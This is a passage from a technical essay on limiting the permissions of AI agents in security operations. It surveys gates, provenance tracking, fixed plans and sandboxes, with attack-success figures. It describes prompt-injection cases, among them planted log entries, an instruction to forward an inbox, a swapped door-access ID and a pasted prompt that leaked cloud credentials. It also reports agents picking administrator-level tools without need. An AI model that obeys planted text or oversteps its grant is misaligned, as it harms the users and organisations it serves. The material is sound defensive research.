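A permission can also be too small. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. *Authorization Architectures* therefore recommends judging a system by the attacks it prevents, how often it wrongly refuses an action, and how much work it makes for users.

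### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent given both weak and strong tools can be relied on to choose sensibly. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, the agent had a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task, so an agent that chose a stronger tool did not need it.

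The first call to each weaker tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would succeed. The stronger tools always worked. The agent had up to five turns, and the researchers counted a violation if it used a stronger tool before trying every weaker one.

Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, two small open-weight models, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In one scenario, a user asked for a routine settings change in a test environment, and a small Qwen model began with an administrator override that bypassed the usual checks.

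Errors led some of the more careful models to choose stronger tools more often. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Models also chose stronger tools relatively often for infrastructure tasks, which include security operations. The rate for these tasks was 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 7.1% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which was Sonnet's highest rate in any category.

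The test is somewhat harsh. Many human technicians would also try a stronger tool after two had failed, and real administrator tools sometimes fail as well. Nothing in the simulation could break, and developers have since released newer models. Still, nobody was attacking these agents, and an intruder who can make a weak tool fail, perhaps by slowing the laptop down, might be able to push an agent towards a stronger one without planting any text.

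Yang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was AgentAlign, an existing method for training agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%. But refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing a less powerful tool for a harmless one. That model's use of unnecessarily powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and another model's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

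They also instructed the agent, as a security principle, to prefer weak tools and to retry before moving to a stronger one. This reduced the problem, but the effect faded once tools began to fail, which is when the instruction matters most.

Training on the problem itself worked better. The researchers showed models examples of good choices, then rewarded them for completing tasks with weaker tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on tasks where it ran real commands, which reduced its use of excess authority by about 7 percentage points. They conclude that such training can't replace permission checks and sandboxing.

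Training is no substitute for removing the stronger tool, because a trained model still chooses it in more than a quarter of scenarios. If the agent in the laptop example has both a narrow script for stopping a process and general permission to run scripts, it may use the general permission when the narrow script times out. Without that permission, it can only retry or ask for help.

### Excess rights in agent skills

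Installing a skill can widen an agent's behaviour even when a company has scoped every tool carefully. Agent skills are packages containing a description, written instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular job, and anyone can publish one on public marketplaces. If a security team installed a skill for analysing a certain type of malware, the skill's author would gain some influence over what the agent does.

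*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often skills do more than the user's task requires. One skill was supposed to record periods of focused work and chart them. When a user asked for the chart, the skill's instructions also had the agent collect network settings and traces of the user's command history, then send data to an outside Telegram account.

Whether an action is excessive depends on the request. Sending a report to an outside server is fine if the user asked for that, but excessive if the user only wanted to read the report. Wu and colleagues count an action as over-privileged if it is of a sensitive type, such as running a command or transmitting data, and either the request didn't authorise it or the agent could complete the task without it. To test whether the action is needed, their system reruns the skill without it and checks whether the user still gets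 what they asked for.

Researchers collected 110,046 agent skills and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and broken packages. Their system found over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 (9.6%) of the remaining skills. About 55% of the affected skills ran unnecessary operations, and the other 45% collected or transmitted too much data. In 5,541 of the 6,590, the problem was in the written instructions, where a scanner that only looks for malicious code would miss it.

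Language models made many of these judgements, so the count depends on how reliable they were. In a test on 200 skills that people had labelled, half of them harmless, the system wrongly flagged six harmless skills and missed five of the others. That error rate could produce thousands of false alarms in a collection where most skills are harmless. But the researchers also checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand and estimate that about 94% of the findings were correct. The count includes carelessly designed skills as well as malicious ones, so it doesn't mean that one skill in ten is an attack.

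Wu and colleagues then rewrote the faulty skills so that the excessive actions would run only when a request called for them. This removed 88.6% of the cases and left the legitimate tasks working. In some of the remaining cases, the agent overlooked the new restriction among the skill's other instructions. Because a restriction written in a skill works only if the model follows it, the agent's credentials and network access must also block what the skill shouldn't do. For example, blocking the agent's access to Telegram prevents it from sending data there, whatever its instructions contain.

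The researchers' removal test is also useful for checking a grant. A team can rerun past alerts in a test environment, removing one right each time. If the agent still reaches the correct result, the grant probably doesn't need that right.

### A grant for the laptop

The procedure gives the following grant for the alert about a suspicious script on a laptop. The numbers are examples that a company would adjust after a trial.

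| Step | Action | Parameters | Machines | Duration | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence (fixed rule) | Copy an investigation package and the suspicious script to storage | None | The laptop in the alert | Once, when the alert arrives | 1 package, 1 file |
| Examine it (reader) | Read the alert and the stored copies | Alert number | None directly | 30 minutes | 40 queries |
| Recommend a response (reader) | Fill in the form | Alert number, plus a verdict and an action from fixed lists | None | The same 30 minutes | 1 form |
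| Stop the process (actor) | Run one vetted script, identified by its hash | Process number and start time, which must match the alert | The laptop in the alert | 5 minutes | 1 process |
| Isolate the laptop (actor) | Use the console's isolation function | None | The laptop in the alert | The same 5 minutes | 1 per alert, 15 a day across the company |

Only the reader contains a model, and it has no session on the laptop. A rule collects the evidence, so the reader doesn't need the Defender permission for investigation packages. That permission could let it close the alert it was supposed to examine.

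The actor won't stop the process until the evidence is stored. It checks the process's start time because operating systems reuse process numbers, and a number from the alert may belong to a different program a few minutes later. Only an analyst can reconnect an isolated laptop. If the reader could request reconnection, planted text might cause it to request the release of a laptop that an intruder still controlled. Whether a person must approve the isolation beforehand is a separate decision.

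With ten genuine alerts a day, the rights to change a laptop would exist for a total of 50 minutes a day, each time on one machine, compared with 48,000 machine-hours a day under the standing role.

The grant will sometimes block part of an investigation. If the evidence shows that the intruder has moved to a second laptop, the reader can't examine that laptop without a separate alert for it or an analyst's decision. OpenAI advises pausing in such cases to request more authority instead of quietly widening the agent's access. The company should count these pauses. If the same one occurs every week, the grant for that type of alert is probably too narrow.

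### What a successful injection could still do

Suppose the laptop's log contains the planted entry about a backup fault and its "documented repair", and the reader is completely misled by it. The reader can't run the intruder's repair script, because neither the reader nor the actor can run anything except the vetted script. The reader can't isolate the payroll server either, because the actor accepts only the laptop in the alert as a target.

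The reader could still recommend the wrong action on that laptop. An attacker who wants to disrupt the company could trigger alerts on healthy machines and persuade the reader to recommend isolation each time. Up to 15 employees would lose their network connections before the company-wide cap brought in an analyst. The reader could also recommend stopping a legitimate program if the alert named one, which might happen when an intruder has misused the company's backup software.

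The planted text could also lead the reader to reveal passwords, since the stored evidence it reads may contain them. The reader can't pass them on through the form, but many companies will also want a written explanation in the ticket. That explanation would be free text, so it could expose a password to everyone who can open the ticket. The company should also keep the explanation away from other agents, as with any text written by an agent that has read hostile material.

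The most serious remaining failure is a wrongly dismissed alert. An agent can make this mistake without permission to run anything, so tighter permissions can't prevent it.

Analysts can catch some of these errors by rechecking a random sample of dismissed alerts. If they recheck one in ten, they have a 10% chance of finding a single wrong dismissal. But if the same planted text led the reader to dismiss alerts from 60 laptops, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^60, or about 99.8%. With 190 dismissals a day and 15 minutes per recheck, the sampling would take nearly five hours of analysts' time each day.

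## Enforcing limits outside the model

A grant like the one for the laptop has no effect until software enforces it. If a company only puts the grant's limits in the agent's prompt, they hold only as long as the model follows them.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested how well a model follows a written policy when nobody is attacking it. They gave a model with 26 billion parameters an airline's policy and had it handle simulated customer requests. Of the 353 tool calls that changed something, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy. The share was still 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, did worse, at 86.9%.

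Newer models may follow such instructions more reliably, but a model that will probably refuse an action is not a substitute for an authorisation check. Christodorescu and colleagues add that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a policy, and that attackers can search efficiently for harmless-looking text that makes it fail.

A tool-call policy lets ordinary code, rather than the model, decide whether a call runs. This code, the gate, sits between the model and its tools and checks every call before it runs. It can consider the tool, the arguments, the target machine and the context, such as how long ago the alert arrived. It makes the same decision for the same call in the same circumstances, however persuasive the text the model has read. This makes the gate a privilege boundary, as long as the agent can't get the console's key and bypass the gate.

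Designers of such gates must decide what the code checks. Some write rules about individual calls, some track where each piece of data came from, and some fix the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted.

### Rules on tool calls

In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues describe a simple form for rules on tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a named tool, subject to conditions on the tool's arguments. A condition can require an exact value, a number below a limit, a value from a list, or text that matches a pattern.

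The gate checks each call against the rules for that tool, starting with the "forbid" rules. If no "forbid" rule matches and an "allow" rule does, the call runs. If no rule matches, the gate blocks the call. It can then stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy has to expand to allow reading email and posting on Slack. After the agent looks up the right Slack account, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that account.

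One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The model follows it and generates the call, but the gate blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. The agent receives an error message and then posts the summary.

Nobody could write rules like these by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent works. An attacker might mislead this model too. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, the solver checks whether the new policy P′ satisfies

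A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change takes effect immediately if the new policy allows only calls that the old one already allowed. If the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked, the change needs approval. Only 6% of the changes in the researchers' tests needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to redirect agents doing simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones.

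The solver contributed little to these results. The researchers set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the low rates mostly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. GPT-4o's first policy, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

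*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text may lead Progent's update step to relax the rules. The solver can detect such a change but can't determine whether the task justifies it. A SOC agent that starts automatically has no user to ask, so it would have to reject every expansion of its permissions or wait for an analyst to review it.

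A company can also set fixed rules that override the model's decisions. For example, a rule against isolating servers would apply no matter what the request or the evidence contained.

Developers can build Progent into an agent's software, or users can run it as a proxy between the agent and its outside tools. The proxy is easier to install because it needs no changes to the agent, but it doesn't cover tools built into the agent. Many coding agents have a built-in shell, so a team that relied on the proxy could leave the most powerful tool unchecked.

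### Turning a written policy into rules

Many companies already have written policies about what their staff may do. NOMOS, a system that Yu and colleagues built at the company Corners, compiles such a document into rules for a gate. It splits the document into clauses and has a language model propose rules for each one, using a fixed, human-prepared list of conditions. The model does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules proposed in a majority of the runs. Ordinary code checks whether each rule can work with the existing tools.

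These checks are necessary because the model can turn a sensible policy clause into a rule that makes the agent's task impossible. One retail policy required staff to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model's rule blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform authentication. Of the 79 rules the model proposed for the airline, 29 had structural defects. After NOMOS repaired or rejected those and merged duplicates, 10 rules remained.

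A rule can also pass the structural checks and still be wrong. A telecoms policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. The faulty rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. A security team could replay past alerts in the same way before turning on a gate.

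NOMOS has two types of rule. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition is true, and a precondition blocks it until some condition is true. If information about the condition is missing, a prohibition lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it. In the laptop grant, "the evidence is in storage" should therefore be a precondition for stopping the process.

The gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so a claim in the model's output that an analyst has approved an isolation has no effect. Tool results can contain an attacker's text, however, so a SOC would have to choose carefully which fields count as facts. Each approval covers only one attempt, and the agent needs a new one before it retries.

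In the airline test, NOMOS reduced the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. In a retail test, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 70.8% instead of 79.2%. Each check takes microseconds and runs without calling a model.

Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient. A policy based on the user's request can't restrict who gets paid if the request doesn't name a recipient. NOMOS blocked these attacks because its rule came from a written policy, which allowed payments only to recipients that the user had named or that appeared in past transactions. But in one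 of the two tasks, the correct recipient appeared only in the bill, so NOMOS also blocked the legitimate payment.

This sort of rule can block a large share of legitimate tasks. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a stricter version stopped all 15 attacks (out of 105) that had been getting through, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the loss across their tests to legitimate tasks in which the agent acts on a target it discovers by reading. A SOC agent that follows an intruder from one laptop to the next does this, because it learns the next laptop's name from the evidence.

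### Tracking where data came from

A system can find out indirectly who chose a target by checking it against a list of approved names. It can also record this directly by labelling data with its source and keeping the label attached as the data moves.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework. Under mandatory access control, central rules limit which data each program may use, and programs can't change those rules. A model and then a human reviewer label every tool in advance. The labels include whether the tool reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are trusted or "unfiltered".

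While the agent works, SEAgent keeps a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to one another. Each policy specifies a path through this graph and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. One policy denies any path from unfiltered external data to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. The path can pass through several agents, so an attacker can't avoid this policy by having one agent pass an instruction to another.

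With four such policies, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. Checking the policies took between 3 and 6 milliseconds. The framework also controls which earlier data an agent can recall. On API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tool-using tasks, this memory mechanism added about 1,250 tokens and one to four seconds per task. The share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% overall, and from 74.4% to 50.0% on tasks that needed two tools.

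SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, so a missing or incorrect label can let an attack through. Its labels are also too coarse for a SOC. If the company labels its log reader as unfiltered, the policy blocks every isolation that follows a log read, including the correct ones, but labeling it as trusted makes an attacker's log entry trusted too.

The company needs to label individual fields. The EDR sensor supplies the laptop's name, LT-0417, in the alert, while the planted entry in the application log lists the payroll server as the source of the trouble. The harness can label the first name "sensor" and the second "outsider". A rule requires the target of an isolation to carry the label "sensor", so the gate blocks any call whose target came from the log entry.

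It is difficult to keep the label attached to the name. If a model reads both names and then generates a call, the gate receives only the text of a machine's name, with no record of which source the model copied it from. The software could give all output the least trusted label in the model's context, but this would again block every isolation.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a better arrangement that uses two models. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text and stores its answer under a variable name. A planning model decides which tools to call, but it sees only the variable name, not the value. When a tool runs, ordinary software replaces the name with the value. The software can check the value's label then, because no model has had the chance to copy the value without its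 label.

CaMeL, a defence that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, enforces limits outside the model. As Christodorescu and colleagues explain, the agent first writes a program to complete the user's task. Software can then analyse how data would move through the program and which actions it would reach.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated an attack on CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The homeowner asked the agent to let in her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access to the ID in it. But an attacker had added text to the message that gave a different ID, so the agent made the planned calls with the wrong ID and granted access to the attacker.

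A rule against taking IDs from messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's request, which required the agent to get the ID from a message. The laptop example avoids this conflict because the alert already contains the correct target. Even there, labeling the target doesn't protect the decision whether to act. The planted entry can still lead the reader to conclude that LT-0417 is harmless. If the agent then does nothing, no untrusted value reaches a tool, so a check on tool inputs would not catch the mistake.

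### Fixing the plan first

CaMeL's plan comes from the user's request alone. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat this as one of several designs that follow the same principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs:

- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results, so planted text in the results can't influence it.
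- **Plan then execute:** the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, for another program to combine.
- **Dual model:** a planning model handles untrusted values only by name, while a quarantined model reads them.
- **Code then execute:** the model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL.
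- **Context minimisation:** software removes the user's request from the context after the agent has acted on it, so a malicious request can't influence the final reply.

A fixed plan prevents an attacker from adding tool calls, but the attacker can still change the data passed to the planned calls. For example, if a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to a manager and the address is part of the plan, planted text in the calendar can't add another recipient, but it can change the contents of the email.

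The reader's fixed form in the laptop grant is already a version of map-reduce. If each alert has its own reader with a fresh context, text that an attacker plants on one laptop can't affect the verdict on another unless the attacker plants it there too.

A fixed plan is harder to use when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep most of the plan's protection while allowing some changes. A model reads the user's request and writes a short sequence of tool calls, with a checklist of the values each call should contain. The system compares every later call with this plan.

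If the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT approves calls that only read data. For calls that write data or affect an outside party, a second model checks whether the departure fits the user's request, and DRIFT refers the call to the user if it doesn't. Another component looks for instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request and removes them before they enter the agent's memory.

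The researchers tested these parts on AgentDojo by adding them one at a time to an agent based on GPT-4o mini. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time and the agent completed 63.6% of ordinary tasks. A strict plan reduced the attack success rate to 2.1%, but task completion fell to 43.2%. Allowing approved changes to the plan raised task completion to 58.5% and attack success to 5.4%. The full system, which also filters planted instructions, had an attack success rate of 1.4% and completed 57.3% of tasks.

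Most of the recovered tasks therefore depend on a model's judgement of whether a change is acceptable. An attacker may be able to influence that judgement, so this part of DRIFT is closer to model-based approval than to a privilege boundary. Automatically approving read-only calls would also be risky on endpoints, where an unplanned read can bring a stored password into the agent's context.

### Attack rates, completed tasks and cost

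The figures for ordinary tasks in Progent's own AgentDojo test come from Yu and colleagues, and the CaMeL measurements come from Li and colleagues. The attack and task columns show the result without the defence, then with it.

| Defence and source | Test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | 79.4%, 76.3% | Model calls to write and update rules |
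| Progent (Yu and colleagues) | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5%, 5.6% | 79.2%, 62.5% | Model calls to write and update rules |
| Progent (Li and colleagues) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 30.7%, 9.4% | 48.3%, 45.6% (during attacks) | 3.2 times the tokens |
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% | Microseconds per call |
| SEAgent (Ji and colleagues) | AgentDojo for attacks, API-Bank for tasks | 39.1%, 0% | 73.0%, 68.3% (correct tool calls) | About 1,250 tokens and 1–4 seconds per task |
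| CaMeL (Li and colleagues) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 30.7%, 0% | 63.6%, about 38% | 7.4 times the tokens |
| DRIFT (Li and colleagues) | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 30.7%, 1.4% | 63.6%, 57.3% | 2.9 times the tokens |

Progent's attack success rate is 1.0% in its developers' test, 5.6% in Yu and colleagues' test and 9.4% in Li and colleagues' test. The tests used different models, and Progent relies on a model to write its rules, so the results should vary somewhat. But each rival team also found its own system worked better than Progent. A company should therefore test a defence with its own model and tasks instead of relying on the published figure.

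CaMeL's results also depend heavily on the model. Yu and colleagues report that it reduced the share of tasks completed by 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations.

Progent and DRIFT also test attacks designed against their own defences. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly, in DRIFT's case from 1.4% to about 2%. This is encouraging, but a determined outsider may find an attack that neither paper tried.

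The defences did much worse on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of open-ended tasks where an agent often can't know the next step in advance. Li and colleagues found that all the defences they tested performed poorly, and that CaMeL completed none of the tasks. On AgentDojo, they found that strict plans worked about as well as flexible ones for tasks of one or two steps, but success fell sharply from three steps onwards. Investigating a new type of intrusion is more like the AgentDyn tasks, while a routine response to a familiar alert can fit in a short plan.

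### Why a list of permitted commands gives weak assurance

All the results in the table involve well-defined tools, such as one that sends a stated amount to a stated account. Shi and colleagues also ran Progent with OpenHands, a coding agent, but the tasks still came from AgentDojo. None of these figures measures how well a gate judges shell commands.

That is a serious gap, because a gate can't assess a script the way it assesses a payment. In a call to isolate a machine, the tool's name gives the action and the argument gives the target, but the argument in a call to run a script is itself a program. The gate can check the script's name, size or hash, but it can't in general determine what the script will do. A script can assemble a file name from fragments, download more code or behave differently on different machines.

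Better analysis tools can't fully solve this. Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible script, whether that script will have a particular effect. A gate could refuse every script it can't fully analyse, but that would block many ordinary administrative scripts.

Teams often compromise with an allowlist of the command names an agent may use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that sorts a user's files and might need only "find", which searches for files, and "mv", which moves them. Even with these seemingly harmless commands, planted text could lead the model to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The allowlist would not block this because both commands are permitted.

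Even "find" may be too powerful to allow, because it has options that delete files or start other programs. The researchers warn that an agent restricted to such a command could still run arbitrary code if the gate doesn't check the command's arguments properly.

Checking the arguments helps only if the gate interprets the command exactly as the shell will. Shells replace variables with their values, expand wildcards into lists of files and run several commands from one line, so a text pattern that seems strict can match a command that does something extra. Starting a program without a shell and passing each argument separately is safer, although this doesn't make a dangerous program harmless.

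An allowlist can still prevent mistakes, such as an agent shutting down a server because it misunderstood a request. It offers little protection when an attacker can influence the arguments.

The gate works better at a point where it is clear what an action would do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same problem with agents that operate a web browser, where a rule about mouse clicks makes little sense because a click can do almost anything. The ceLLMate system therefore checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, which show what the clicks would do. On endpoints, the equivalent is a request to the EDR console that names an action and a machine.

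This only helps if the request is specific. A live response request to run an arbitrary script gives the gate no more information than a shell command would, whereas the laptop grant's script for stopping a process does one known thing. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL's design also assumes tools with clear meanings. When a case requires an arbitrary script, a gate can limit the machine and the time, and operating-system limits have to contain whatever the script does.

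### The laptop's isolation rule

Isolation is easy to turn into a rule because it is a single action with a single target. Suppose the grant's actor program receives its rights for the alert on LT-0417 at 10:20. With the grant's time limit and caps, the rule in a simplified notation would be:

```
allow isolate_machine when
    machine == "LT-0417"
    and current_time < 10:25
    and isolations_for_this_alert < 1
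    and isolations_today < 15
```

The first condition fits Progent's rules, which compare a call's arguments with fixed values. The others depend on the time and on earlier calls, so the gate also needs a clock and two counters. In a system like NOMOS, the gate would evaluate these as named conditions, using its recorded facts.

At 10:22, the reader recommends isolation and the actor requests it for LT-0417. The agent hasn't isolated anything for this alert, and the company's total for the day is six isolations. All four conditions hold, so the gate passes the call to the console.

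Suppose the planted log entry contains the number of a different alert, about the payroll server, and causes the reader to enter that number on its form. The actor looks up the alert and requests isolation of the payroll server. The request is within the time limit and both caps, but the gate refuses it because the machine doesn't match. The gate should also notify an analyst, because a request for the wrong machine suggests either a software fault or an attack.

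The refusal works only if the company's software copies the name "LT-0417" from the original alert into the rule before the reader examines any evidence. If the reader supplied the name, an attacker could influence the rule.

The gate must also check and update its counters in one step. Otherwise, two requests that arrived together when the total was 14 could both pass, and the company would isolate 16 machines. If the gate crashes, requests should fail instead of going straight to the console.

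## Isolating the place where code runs

A tool-call policy can control whether a script starts, but not what it does next. The script can start other programs, and as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out, the harness can't monitor or control them. The operating system can, because a program must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file, connect to the network or start another program.

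A sandbox makes the operating system refuse some of the actions that an agent's commands attempt. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent. The operating system launches each command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts has the same restrictions.

These limits apply regardless of why the model takes an action, even when a legitimate user gives the harmful instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter for planted text would not have caught the instruction, because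 it came from the user. Blocking either the outgoing connection or access to the credentials file would have prevented the theft.

### Four places to run a script

A **process sandbox** runs the script on the endpoint's own operating system, under extra restrictions. It starts almost instantly and can work on the user's real files. But it shares the endpoint's kernel and often most of its files. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine but write only in the folder where the user started it.

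The restrictions are only as strong as the part of the system that enforces them. Wiesen's first version for Windows discouraged network use by changing settings that many programs follow, but a program could ignore them and connect anyway. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks that account's outgoing traffic. This setup is more complicated and needs administrator rights.

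A process sandbox may also cover only part of an agent system. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not file tools or hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at certain events), which still run directly on the host.

A **container** gives the script its own files and process list, but it still uses the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) says that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for the script to escape. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second, simplified kernel between the container and the host. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* explains that gVisor intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself. This slows down programs that make many system calls.

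A **small virtual machine**, or microVM, has its own minimal kernel. To reach the host, an attacker has to break out through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Start-up time is no longer much of an obstacle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hosted service whose microVMs start in under 200 milliseconds. NVIDIA considers virtualisation overhead to be often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

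Virtual machines have other drawbacks. Anthropic first ran its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, entirely inside one, so the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It later moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Security teams also found that their EDR sensors couldn't inspect the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

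A **disposable remote machine** runs the script on hardware separate from the endpoint, and the company deletes the machine after the task. It has none of the endpoint's files unless somebody copies them over, which makes it the safest of the four options for the endpoint but the least convenient for work that depends on the endpoint's current state. Wiesen rejected even a local disposable machine for Codex, partly because a coding agent needs the user's actual files and tools.

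| Environment | Shared with the endpoint | What it stops | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, hardware and any files the rules leave open | Forbidden file and network access, including by programs the script starts | Detailed rules, and exposure to kernel flaws |
| Container | Kernel, hardware and shared folders | Access to the endpoint's other files and processes | Preparing an image, and exposure to kernel flaws |
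| Small virtual machine | Hardware and shared folders | The same, plus direct attacks on the endpoint's kernel | Memory, start-up failures and a blind spot for EDR |
| Disposable remote machine | Only what someone copies or connects to it | Direct access to the endpoint | Copying files, and no view of the endpoint's live state |

A stronger isolation boundary does not protect the data inside it. A script in a virtual machine can still ruin a project folder that the user has shared with write access, and it can leak the folder's contents if the machine has open network access.

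### NVIDIA's three required controls

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents in any environment. Each blocks a different step an attacker would take after getting an agent to run a script.

The first control limits **outbound network connections** to known destinations. An attacker usually wants the script to connect to their own server so they can control the machine directly or copy data from it. NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS, because a lookup can itself carry data out. In NVIDIA's assessments of working agents, strict limits forced the red team to send every step through the agent, which was slower and less reliable. The team had to keep the agent cooperative and restart it when it began refusing requests.

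If the list of approved destinations includes a file storage service, a script may be able to upload the company's files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic therefore advises treating each entry as permission to use everything the destination offers. Besides checking where requests are going, Cowork now checks that those to Anthropic's own service carry the current session's token.

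The second control blocks **writes outside the workspace**, the folder the agent is supposed to work in. This prevents a script from planting code that later runs without the sandbox's restrictions. Without this control, an attacker could edit files that run automatically when the user opens a terminal, change configuration files that determine where programs send data, or replace a program the user runs every day.

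The third control blocks **writes to configuration files**, even inside the workspace. An agent's configuration can define hooks and start-up commands, which often run outside the sandbox. If the files are part of a shared project, a malicious change can also reach every colleague who copies the project. NVIDIA would not let a user approve such a write, so the user would have to edit the file personally. This control would have stopped the malicious library that wrote an AGENTS.md file for Codex, if the library's code ran inside the sandbox.

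The malicious program in AI Now's Friendly Fire demonstration could still have run with all three controls in place. It would have had trouble contacting an operator or persisting after the session, but it could have damaged the workspace and read any file the agent could access. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace but does not require it. For an agent on an administrator's laptop, it makes sense to require that too.

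### Keeping secrets out of the environment

Blocking the network doesn't protect a password that the agent can read. NVIDIA's red team often obtained credentials through the chat window when it could not get a direct connection. The team gave the agent ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, then suggested that the errors were related to the credentials. Anthropic also points out that files the agent reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

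Developers commonly pass keys to a program as environment variables, which keeps them off the disk. This is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in that environment, but an agent that can run commands there can print all the keys with one command.

NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task requires, ideally as short-lived tokens from a separate program called a broker.

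Keeping the main credential outside the sandbox is safer still. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token, and the agent gets a credential with narrower access to the code. Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a session token, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's credentials.

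A broker or proxy prevents an attacker from stealing the main key, but the attacker can still misuse the key through the agent. If the proxy accepts any request from the sandbox, it becomes another confused deputy. The proxy needs to check the action and target of each request, as a tool-call gate does.

### When the action has to happen on the real machine

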